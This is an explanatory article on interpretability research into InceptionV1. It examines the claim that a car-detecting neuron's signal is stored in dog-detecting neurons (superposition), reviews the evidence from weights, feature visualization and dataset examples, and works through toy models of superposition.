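# Cars stored in dog-detecting neurons: the superposition example in InceptionV1

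## InceptionV1 and how its neurons are studied

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and it set a new state of the art in that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It later became a popular subject of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an article in the online journal Distill, described a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 that detects cars. It reported that the network spreads the car signal in the next layer over neurons that mainly detect dogs, an arrangement it named superposition.

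Judging that report takes some acquaintance with the network's layout, and with the ways people find out what a neuron responds to.

### Layers, branches and neurons

The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers of weights. Most of these weights are in nine "Inception modules", blocks that run four operations in parallel on the same input and stack the results into one output. Interpretability researchers usually treat each module as one layer and call them mixed3a to mixed5b. The car example involves mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d, the fourth, fifth and sixth modules. All three work on a 14 by 14 grid, so neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the input image.

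The four operations, or branches, differ mainly in how much of the grid they take in at once. A convolution is a weighted sum over a small window, with the same weights at every position. One branch uses a 1×1 window, one a 3×3 window and one a 5×5 window, while the last takes the maximum over a neighbourhood (pooling) and then applies a 1×1 convolution. Szegedy and colleagues give these widths, with the size of an intermediate "bottleneck" in brackets:

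| Layer | Total channels | 1×1 branch | 3×3 branch | 5×5 branch | Pooling branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4b | 512 | 160 | 224 (112) | 64 (24) | 64 |
| mixed4c | 512 | 128 | 256 (128) | 64 (24) | 64 |
| mixed4d | 528 | 112 | 288 (144) | 64 (32) | 64 |

In this literature, a neuron is one channel of such a layer, with one set of weights applied at all 196 positions. Mixed4c therefore has 512 neurons, even though it produces about 100,000 numbers for every image. The label 4c:447 means channel 447 of mixed4c.

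The branches are partly there for engineering efficiency, but they also affect where features end up. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 channels. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found that the 5×5 branches of later layers, mixed4b to mixed4e, tend towards animal features. ImageNet's categories include about a hundred kinds of dog, which Olah and colleagues think is why the network has so many neurons for dog parts.

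### What a weight between two neurons looks like

Write $a_i(p)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ at position $p$. For a plain convolution, neuron $j$ in the next layer computes

$$a_j(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} W_{ij}(\delta)\, a_i(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $\delta$ runs over the offsets in the window (25 of them for a 5×5 window) and $b_j$ is a constant. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces any negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A neuron is therefore either silent or active to some degree.

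For fixed $i$ and $j$, the weights $W_{ij}(\delta)$ can be drawn as a small grid with one number per offset. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the full set of weights between two layers as a four-dimensional array, and fixing an input channel and an output channel leaves a two-dimensional slice. A positive entry means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative entry means that it inhibits it. For example, Olah and colleagues found that the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are strongly positive along the curve and slightly negative or zero around it.

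The bottlenecks complicate this. In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, a 1×1 convolution first squeezes the incoming channels into a much smaller number, and only then does the larger convolution run. For the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, the 512 channels of mixed4c shrink to 32 before they feed 64 output channels. This cuts the number of weights from 819,200 to 67,584, but it also means that no single stored weight links a neuron in mixed4c to a neuron in this branch. Olah and colleagues get around the problem by multiplying the two steps together:

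$$W_{ij}(\delta) = \sum_k U_{ik}\, V_{kj}(\delta)$$

Here $U$ holds the 1×1 weights, $V$ holds the weights of the larger convolution, and $k$ runs over the bottleneck channels. The article's weight diagrams show the product, which is an ordinary 5×5 grid.

As the article acknowledges, this ignores the ReLU on the bottleneck channels. Suppose a mixed4c neuron has a negative weight to a bottleneck channel, and that channel has a negative weight to a mixed4d neuron. The product of the two weights is positive, which indicates excitation. In the running network, the excitation occurs only while other inputs keep the bottleneck channel above zero, because pushing the channel down further once it is at zero changes nothing.

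Voss, Cammarata and colleagues defend the shortcut of multiplying out weights across layers because a bottleneck compresses so much that its channels often respond to several unrelated things, and the wider layer behind it is easier to understand. They also give a case where the shortcut goes wrong. Neuron 3b:345 detects object boundaries by a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. Some earlier neurons excite it in one of these situations and inhibit it in the other, so the multiplied-out weights nearly cancel, making those neurons appear to have no influence. A strong and orderly grid probably survives the approximation, though the exact size of any one entry may not.

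### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can learn little from a grid of weights until they know what the neurons it connects respond to. They have two standard ways to find out, and can then use the weights as a third source of evidence.

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's activation, change the pixels slightly, and repeat, using 2,560 steps for most of their images. Without further constraints, this procedure produces high-frequency static that activates the neuron but resembles nothing. To reduce this static, they jitter, rotate and rescale the image between steps, and optimize it in a form that damps high-frequency patterns. The method is appealing because it is causal, meaning that whatever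 appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more.

Dataset examples are real photographs that activate the neuron, ideally at several levels of strength. They show how the neuron behaves on the inputs it receives, and they can reveal an unexpected second kind of stimulus. But when several features usually appear together, dataset examples can't show which of them activates the neuron. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk for the CVPR 2020 tutorial on interpretable computer vision, Olah gave the example of 4b:409, whose top photographs all show dog heads. The neuron could be detecting dog heads, but the photographs would fit a detector of snouts, or of some special fur found only on heads, equally well. The feature visualization contained snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favours the dog-head interpretation.

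The correction can also run the other way. A single optimized image for 4a:143 suggested that the neuron responds to the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several optimized images that differed from one another. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture instead. The photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

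Both methods favour images that activate a neuron most strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) repeats the criticism that maximally activating images can hide a feature that drives a neuron to, say, 70% of its maximum. For example, if a neuron responds strongly to dogs and moderately to cars, its top photographs might all be of dogs.

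Borowski and colleagues tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what activates a neuron in InceptionV1. They showed people reference images for a neuron and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic feature visualizations and 92% with real photographs as references, where guessing gives 50%. The new photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's activation range, which made the task about as easy as possible. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a harder task, about what causes a neuron to fire. People were right 67% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% with no reference images, and feature visualizations had no significant advantage over other kinds of picture.

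Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, made visualizations for InceptionV1's final-layer units, fed them back through the network, and compared the activations with those from real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic image of a class resembled those for real photographs of that class about as little as activations for photographs of different classes resemble each other. So a visualization may excite a unit through earlier activations that real photographs seldom produce. The experiment covered only final-layer units, where it is known what each unit should detect, so applying the result to a neuron in mixed4d is an extrapolation. Still, the result weakens the claim that visualizations give causal evidence, because knowing that everything in a synthetic image helped to excite a neuron doesn't tell us how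 the neuron comes to fire on a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside dataset examples.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that dataset search can miss informative images, and warns that the hand-made constraints in feature visualization may introduce biases from outside the network. Using the two methods together is more important than usual for the layers discussed here. Bozoukov describes visualizations in the mixed4 layers as very abstract and hard to read alone, though more often than not consistent with the photographs.

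Reading the weights is a direct way to study the network, and it requires neither a sample of images nor an optimizer. If a later neuron has large positive weights from wheel detectors in the lower part of its window, wheels there will push its activation up. But this interpretation is only as accurate as the labels on the neurons, which come from the other two methods. The weights also do not show how often the earlier neuron fires on real images. People look only at the largest weights, and Voss, Cammarata and colleagues admit that they do not know how much the long tail of small ones matters.

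Researchers can test predictions drawn from the weights by editing the network. In an example from Olah's talk, deleting a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right.

### Pure and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "car" or "dog head". A direction is a weighted sum of the activations of the neurons in a layer, $\sum_j v_j a_j$. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. Olah and colleagues propose that features correspond to directions, so a given feature may or may not have its own neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

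Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions in InceptionV1 often look meaningful, though less often than single neurons do. Single neurons are therefore a reasonable but uncertain place to start.

A pure neuron responds to only one feature, which can be broad. A neuron that fires for dog heads at any angle is still pure, because the different views belong to one thing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The standard example is 4e:55, in the layer just after mixed4d, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects some hidden resemblance, such as headlights looking like eyes, because the feature visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things with no common pattern. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already noted the neuron, and its appendix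 says that neurons reacting to multiple unrelated concepts begin to appear in mixed4d.

Such neurons make weights much harder to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections, which cannot be considered individually. All 25 share the same grid of weights. For example, training may have made a weight positive because "car front" is good evidence for "truck". "Cat leg" then also counts as evidence for "truck", only because it shares a neuron with "car front". The weight alone doesn't show which pairing is useful and which are accidental. One has to look at other neurons to find out which meaning activated the neuron.

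By mid-2020 the team had examined thousands of neurons with these methods. Olah estimated that the network had about 10,000 neurons and said that they understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", with about 80% coverage of early vision. (The main layers in the original paper have fewer than 6,000 output channels, so the total presumably includes bottlenecks and other internal units.) Early vision means the first five layers, up to mixed3b, which hold 1,056 neurons. If coverage means the share of neurons understood, the team understood roughly 850 neurons in those layers and only about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network, which includes mixed4c and mixed4d.

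## From one car neuron to several dog neurons

The car example takes up only five short paragraphs, a footnote and some figures in the Distill article. Olah and colleagues follow a car signal through three consecutive layers:

| Layer | Neurons in the figures | What they mainly detect |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4b | 4b:237, 4b:373, 4b:491 | Parts of cars |
| mixed4c | 4c:447 | Cars |
| mixed4d | 4d:241, 4d:277, 4d:417 | Dogs |

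### How mixed4c builds a car detector

According to Olah and colleagues, car windows excite 4c:447 at the top of its receptive field, and wheels excite it at the bottom. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes its three inputs in the figure as the mixed4b neurons with the largest weights to it. Together, these inputs represent wheels, windows and car bodies.

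The neuron's number also gives the size of the patch. Each layer stacks its branches in a fixed order, and given the branch widths of mixed4c, channel 447 falls in the 5×5 branch. The neuron therefore combines activations from 25 grid positions. Written out for the three part detectors, its activation at position $p$ is

$$a_{\text{car}}(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{\text{parts } i}\sum_{\delta} W_i(\delta)\,a_i(p+\delta) + r(p)\Big)$$

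where $r(p)$ collects the contributions of the other 509 neurons in mixed4b. (As before, this ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck.) For the window detector, the large positive entries of $W_i$ are in the upper rows of the grid, and for the wheel detector they are in the lower rows. This makes a rough template of an upright car. It's a weighted sum and not a checklist, so strong evidence of windows can make up for wheels hidden behind a hedge. It also implies that an upside-down car should excite the neuron much less, though the article doesn't report trying one.

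One might worry about the term $r(p)$. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, use this circuit to ask what justifies leaving out all the other connections, and how much of the neuron's behaviour the three-part version preserves. They also point out that the explanation only moves the problem back a layer, since the wheel detector needs explaining too. Their method scores each connection by how strongly the target neuron's activation depends on it for real images, then deletes the low-scoring ones. In several networks, including Inception, this preserved neurons' responses to 2,000 photographs better than keeping the connections with the largest weights did. Their worked examples come from AlexNet, so they don't answer these questions for 4c:447.

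Rajaram and colleagues took 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and scored each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the later layer's sensitivity to it. They then kept the five neurons in each layer with the highest total scores to the rest of the circuit. These included the car neuron 4c:447 and all three of the mixed4b neurons in the original figure, so a method that also considers activity on real photographs supports the three inputs. But the other neurons it selected in mixed4b and mixed4c also responded selectively to car features, so the network uses more than 4c:447 and its three inputs to detect cars.

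### The step into mixed4d

Olah and colleagues write that instead of forming another car detector in the next layer, the network "spreads its car feature over a number of neurons" that seem mainly to detect other things, in particular dogs. The figure shows three of these neurons, and the text doesn't give a total.

InceptionV1 has many dog neurons because ImageNet has so many breeds to tell apart. The article's preceding example describes an elaborate circuit for recognizing dog heads. Two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, run through several layers and inhibit each other. They then converge on neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this circuit, since a detector for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler.

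Rajaram and colleagues extended their search to mixed4d and found car-selective neurons there too, which calls for some caution about the article's claim that the layer has no pure car detector. The finding doesn't flatly contradict that claim, because a neuron can be selective for some feature of cars without being a pure detector of whole cars. The search also used only car photographs, so its scores could not show whether the same neurons respond to dogs. Rajaram and colleagues do show the photographs that excite each neuron most, but a weaker second stimulus could easily be absent from those. Still, the result suggests that some of the car signal continues through neurons that respond mainly to cars, so it may be safer to say that the network spreads the signal over both these neurons and dog neurons.

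InceptionV1 has no connection that bypasses mixed4d, so any information the final layers use to recognize a car must pass through that layer. The dog neurons might hold most of that information, or only a small share that the network could do without.

### The argument that the mixing is deliberate

InceptionV1 has a pure car neuron in mixed4c and mixes cars with dogs only afterwards. Olah and colleagues conclude from this order that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They contrast InceptionV1 with a hypothetical network in which detecting cars and detecting dogs are deeply intertwined. Polysemantic neurons would be hard to avoid in that network, because it would never have separated the two features.

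If the network can compute "car" separately in mixed4c, then an inability to separate cars from dogs can't be the reason they share neurons in mixed4d. Hamblin and colleagues found something similar in an AlexNet neuron that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. They trimmed the network once to preserve the neuron's response to terriers and once to preserve its response to cylinders. Each trimmed version needed far fewer connections to preserve its own response than to preserve the other. The two versions shared most of their first-layer connections and diverged after that. When Hamblin and colleagues instead split the images at random, so that each half contained both terriers and cylinders, the two trimmed versions were nearly the same. So this polysemantic neuron also combines features that the network computes by separate routes.

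"Deliberate" suggests more than this, though. Training adjusts weights to reduce classification error and has no intentions. The word could mean that sharing neurons lowers the error, so training favours it, or only that sharing does little harm, so training never removes it. A pure car neuron before the mixed ones fits both readings and doesn't rule out other causes of polysemantic neurons.

Olah and colleagues believe sharing is useful because it lets the network use fewer neurons for cars and keep the rest for more important tasks. The car feature is spread over several neurons that already exist for dogs, so it needs no neuron of its own. A footnote adds that high-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions. Since mixed4d is slightly wider than mixed4c, the pressure to save neurons would have to come from mixed4d having more features to represent,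 or more valuable ones. The article doesn't count these features.

The saving depends on cars and dogs not appearing together. If a photograph contains only one of them, activity in the shared neurons has only one correct interpretation. A photograph of a dog leaning out of a car window breaks this condition. The article gives no figure for how common such photographs are in ImageNet, so the condition is plausible but unmeasured.

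### What the evidence supports

The argument depends on 4c:447 being pure, and the article is much more thorough about its curve detectors than about its car detector. For curves, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence:

- feature visualizations
- photographs from the dataset
- synthetic images of curves
- rotated photographs, which one detector stops responding to as the next one starts
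- the weights that build the detectors
- the later neurons that use them
- a version of the circuit with weights set by hand

Even then, they allow that the neuron might also respond to some rare second stimulus. For the car neuron, the text describes only the weights that build it. Rajaram and colleagues say the team identified it through feature visualization, and their own figure adds the photographs that activate it most. This evidence makes a reasonable case that the neuron detects cars, but a weaker case that it detects nothing else.

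One item on the list that Olah and colleagues give in favour of the curve detectors is that later neurons using them, such as circle and spiral detectors, naturally involve curves. By the same test, a neuron that feeds dog detectors looks a little less like a pure car neuron. They instead take the connection as evidence of superposition, which is fair if other evidence has already established that 4c:447 is pure. Without that evidence, someone could reasonably suspect that it responds to some pattern that cars and dogs share.

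The evidence for what happens in mixed4d is mostly about connections. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* says that the car neuron "seems to be connected to" many polysemantic neurons, including putative dog detectors. A connected neuron may still not respond to a car. Suppose a dog neuron has a constant of −2 and a car contributes +1.5. The total is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. If a dog then adds +3, the neuron's activation is 2.5, instead of the 1 it would be without the car. In this hypothetical case, the car affects the neuron only when a dog is also present, which is when the signal is least useful. Ruling this out would require statistics on the neurons' activations for photographs of cars without dogs, which the article's text doesn't give.

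The text also doesn't give any weight values for this circuit or say where the three dog neurons rank among all the neurons that 4c:447 feeds. The figures do link the neurons to an online weight explorer, where readers can look into the weights. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a companion article, handles this better for the early layers. It lets readers click on a neuron to see its weights to the 50 neurons it is most connected to in the layer before and the layer after, a feature included partly to reassure those who worry about cherry-picking.

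Even large weights would not show that a connection is important. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on composite images that joined pictures from two categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They then tried to remove one of the two concepts by cutting the neurons they had associated with it. Cutting neurons chosen by their own scoring method had a large effect on the classifications, but cutting neurons chosen for their large weights had a negligible effect, as did cutting random ones. The experiment covers only the last three layers of a modified network, so it doesn't show that the weights from 4c:447 to the dog neurons are unimportant.

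The direct test is to intervene on the circuit. Olah and colleagues write that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They announce such a test for the dog-head circuit, but the article reports no edit or ablation (switching neurons off to see what changes) for the car circuit.

Rajaram and colleagues intervened on their enlarged car circuit in the ordinary InceptionV1. They replaced the activations along its paths with activations from a photograph in the banana category, then measured how much the network's output on sports cars changed. It changed more than when they replaced the activations of neurons chosen by weight, by influence on the car categories, or at random. So the car-selective neurons in these layers affect how the network classifies cars. The experiment didn't isolate the neurons that mainly detect dogs, so their contribution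 to recognizing cars is still unknown.

Olah was cautious about the general lesson. In the tutorial talk a few months after the article, Olah still listed "Why does it form?" as an open question about polysemanticity. Olah also asked whether there are features that nobody notices because they are always small parts of many neurons. A car feature stored only in dog neurons would be an example.

The article also doesn't trace how a later layer would recover the car feature from the mixed signal, or name a neuron that does so. Olah and colleagues write that, as long as cars and dogs don't occur together, the network "can accurately retrieve the dog feature in a later layer". That shows only that storing cars in dog neurons doesn't interfere with dog detection. The car is the feature without a neuron of its own, so the storage is useful only if a later layer can recover the car too. This recovery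 needs explaining because an active dog neuron looks the same whether a car or a dog activated it. The polysemantic neuron 4e:55, in the next layer, responds to the fronts of cars, but the article doesn't connect it to this circuit.

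## How dog neurons can also carry a car signal

A later layer can distinguish a car from a dog by the pattern across several dog neurons, as long as the two produce different patterns and few features are active at once. The following example uses invented numbers, not weights measured in InceptionV1.

### Four features in three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons, one for snouts, one for floppy ears and one for dog fur. A snout produces the activations (1, 0, 0), an ear (0, 1, 0) and fur (0, 0, 1). No neuron is left for cars, so the network stores "car" as $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$, an activation of about 0.58 in each neuron. When several features are present, their activations add.

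A later layer recovers a feature with a readout, a weighted sum of the neurons. No set of weights gives the ideal car readout, which would be 1 for a car and 0 for each of the three dog features. A snout activates only the first neuron, so the readout for a snout is 0 only if that neuron's weight is 0. Ears and fur likewise require weights of 0 on the other two neurons, and with all three weights at 0, the readout for a car is also 0.

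A ReLU gets around this by discarding small false readings. Let each readout take the dot product of the activations with the feature's own direction, subtract a threshold of 0.6, and replace negative results with zero:

$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac{a_1+a_2+a_3}{\sqrt3} - 0.6\Big), \qquad \text{snout} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 0.6)$$

The ear and fur readouts work like the snout readout. Before the subtraction, a snout gives 0.58 on the car readout, and a car gives 0.58 on every dog readout. These false signals are interference, and the threshold is just high enough to remove them.

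| Present in the image | Activations | Car reading | Snout, ear and fur readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.40 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Snout | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.40, 0, 0 |
| Car and snout | 1.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.98, 0, 0 |
| Snout and ear | 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.40, 0.40, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is detected correctly, but its reading is 0.4 instead of 1. Later weights could fix this by multiplying every reading by 2.5. When a car and a snout appear together, both register, but each adds 0.58 to the other's reading, so both readings are more than twice as high as they would be alone.

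Two dog features cause a worse problem because they produce a false car reading of 0.55, higher than the 0.4 of a real car. Raising the threshold can't help, because the two dog features reach 1.15 before the subtraction and the car reaches only 1. Changing the weights can't help either, because the average car reading over the three possible pairs of dog features is always 1.15 times the reading for a real car. If all three dog features are present at a strength of 0.58, the activations are identical to those for a car, so no method could tell the two apart.

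So the condition Olah and colleagues give, that cars and dogs don't occur together, isn't enough to recover the car. The dog neurons that share the car signal must also rarely fire together. This is hard to meet when the neurons detect snouts, ears and fur, which usually appear on the same dog. By contrast, when features are at full strength, the dog readouts correctly register which dog features are present in every combination, with or without a car.

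Spreading the car feature over more neurons makes false readings less likely. If the network spreads it evenly over $N$ dog neurons, each dog feature contributes $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the car readout. With 25 neurons that is 0.2, so five dog features must be active at once to match the readout from a real car.

### How many directions fit

The Distill article's footnote about almost perpendicular directions concerns how far this kind of sharing can go. Two directions are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their dot product is zero, and then neither interferes with the other. A space with $m$ dimensions fits only $m$ mutually orthogonal directions. If small overlaps are allowed, such as dot products of up to 0.1 between directions of length 1, the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$. This is plausible because the dot product of two random directions is a sum of many small positive and negative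 terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 0.04 for a layer with 528 neurons, like mixed4d.

Many more feature directions fit than can be active together, because their small overlaps add up. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) calculated how many active features a readout like the one above can handle when every feature is either fully present or absent. If it must correctly identify every combination of up to $k$ features, $k$ can only be of the order of $\sqrt{m}$. For evenly spread directions that far outnumber 528 dimensions, their formula gives about a dozen. If the combinations are random, unlucky ones are rare, and the limit rises to the order of $m/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of features. In the three-neuron example, their criterion guarantees correct readings for only one active feature at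 a time.

### From word senses to the 2022 definition

The idea of storing several meanings as a sum of overlapping directions is older than the car example. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied it to word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words and that a program learns from the words around them. The word "tie" can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have:

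$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

In their theory, the weight of each sense is its share of the word's occurrences. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two meanings and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) was about 0.9 with ten pairs and about 0.76 with 30,000.

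A single vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so Arora and colleagues looked for parts that many words share. They used sparse coding, which rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a common set, here about 2,000 "discourse atoms". The vectors for "tie", "shoe" and "jacket", for example, can share a clothing atom. The vector for "tie" always contains all its senses, but in the car example the features present in mixed4d change from image to image, so it matters how often they occur together.

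Olah and colleagues don't cite the work on word senses. They came to superposition through polysemantic neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then built a small model of the idea that they could train and analyse. In a revised version of the paper, they name the work on word senses as the earliest reference they know of, and describe the research on polysemantic neurons as running in parallel. Gabriel Goh contributed to both lines of research. He extended the word-sense idea to other kinds of embedding and co-authored the Distill article.

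In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues also changed the definition of superposition from spreading a feature over shared neurons, as in the Distill article, to representing more features than a layer has dimensions. The three-neuron example meets both definitions, but a network that spread cars over dog neurons despite having enough neurons for every feature would meet only the first. In a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also require that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. Their definition is stricter than the earlier ones about whether features can be recovered, and the car example leaves open whether a later layer can recover the car.

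### When sharing pays

Elhage and colleagues imagine a large network with one neuron for every feature, and ask whether a narrower layer can store those activations and give them back. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. A value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstructs it:

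$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ takes the dot product of $h$ with every feature's direction, and $b$ adds a constant to each result. The three-neuron example has this form, with $b = -0.6$ for all four features. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce a weighted error:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

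The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Their example of a very important feature is a floppy-ear detector in a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the model kept the five most important features and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting them overlap, beginning with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five, however sparse the features were.

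The loss for an input with just one active feature explains the difference. With that feature at full strength, and summing over which feature it is, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls when the model represents a feature well, an effect that Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second sum is interference. Negative overlaps add nothing to it because the ReLU removes them, and a negative constant lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too. In the three-neuron example, 0.58 − 0.6 is below zero, so the second sum vanishes. However, the constant increases the first sum, because a feature that should come out as 1 comes out as 0.4. In the version without a ReLU, overlaps of either sign add to the loss, and storing extra features is never worth it.

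This formula leaves out inputs with several active features, where interference is harder to remove. Sparsity makes those inputs rare. If two independent features are each present in 10% of inputs, they occur together in 1%. If each is present in 1%, they occur together in 0.01%. As features become rarer, the benefit of storing each one falls in proportion to its frequency, but the harm from collisions falls with the square of that frequency.

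The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With $W = [1, -1]$, the model stores $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It recovers either feature exactly when the other is absent. If both are present at full strength, they cancel and both outputs are zero. If the features are independent and equally important, each is present with probability $p$, and $b$ is zero, the average loss is $p^2/3$, compared with $p/3$ if the model drops the second feature. At $p = 0.1$, the loss from sharing the dimension is a tenth of the loss from dropping a feature.

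In trained models of this size, the second feature could be dropped, share the dimension with the first, or have it to itself, and the outcome changed abruptly with sparsity and importance. Shi and colleagues later reported that in this two-feature case, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while the unexplained share with a ReLU decoder goes to zero as the features become sparser. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved that overlapping directions also outperform orthogonal ones in larger models when inputs are very sparse. Their proof covers activation functions such as the cube, but not the ReLU.

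### Features that avoid each other

Cars and dogs are anticorrelated, since a patch of a photograph that contains one seldom contains the other. Elhage and colleagues simulated anticorrelated features by allowing at most one feature in a set to be active at a time. They trained models to store two sets of two features in two dimensions. The models put the two features of each set in opposite directions, so each set shared one dimension, as in $W = [1, -1]$. Because the two features are never active together, they never cancel, and no information is lost by sharing the dimension.

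Features that always appeared together ended up orthogonal instead. In a larger experiment, a model with ten dimensions had to represent 20 features, split into two such bundles of ten. It kept the features within each bundle nearly orthogonal, so features overlapped mainly with those in the other bundle. A bundle of dog features and a bundle of car features could share one set of neurons in the same way. Elhage and colleagues conclude that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share a neuron, so the pairings in a real network may not be random.

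In mixed4d, the ReLU keeps activations from going below zero, so the network can't store a car as the negative of a dog. Two patterns without negative entries have a dot product of zero only if they have no active neurons in common. A car pattern in the dog neurons therefore always has a positive dot product with some of the dog features, and the network has to remove that interference with a threshold or inhibition from other neurons.

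### A model with real neurons

The basic toy model also lacks anything comparable to a dog neuron. Rotating the stored vector $h$ and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged, so nothing encourages a feature to line up with a single neuron. Applying a ReLU to $h$ changes this. In a model with ten features and five such neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that each neuron served one feature when features were common. When features were very rare, each used a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. But this model only had to copy its input, which doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, and models tended to work around the ReLU when they could.

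The next experiment set a task that does require one. The inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and the model had to output their absolute values:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h+b)$$

Computing a feature's absolute value without sharing neurons takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The model had 100 features and 40 neurons, so it could handle only 20 features this way. When each feature was active in 30% of inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. At 0.1%, all neurons were highly polysemantic.

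Between these extremes, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, and its weaker ones are more mixed. This pattern fits mixed4d better than the basic model does, because mixed4d's neurons have a ReLU and those in the car circuit seem mainly to detect dogs, which would make cars a secondary feature.

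Elhage and colleagues also found a possible solution to the problem of false car readings in one trained absolute-value model, which contained two instances of a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. One neuron stores two features with input weights of 2 and −½, and the output layer reads them with weights of ½ and 2. When the second feature activates the neuron at full strength, it adds ¼ to the first feature's output. The first feature adds 4 to the second feature's output, four times the correct value. Another neuron prevents this error by strongly inhibiting the second output whenever the first feature would disturb it.

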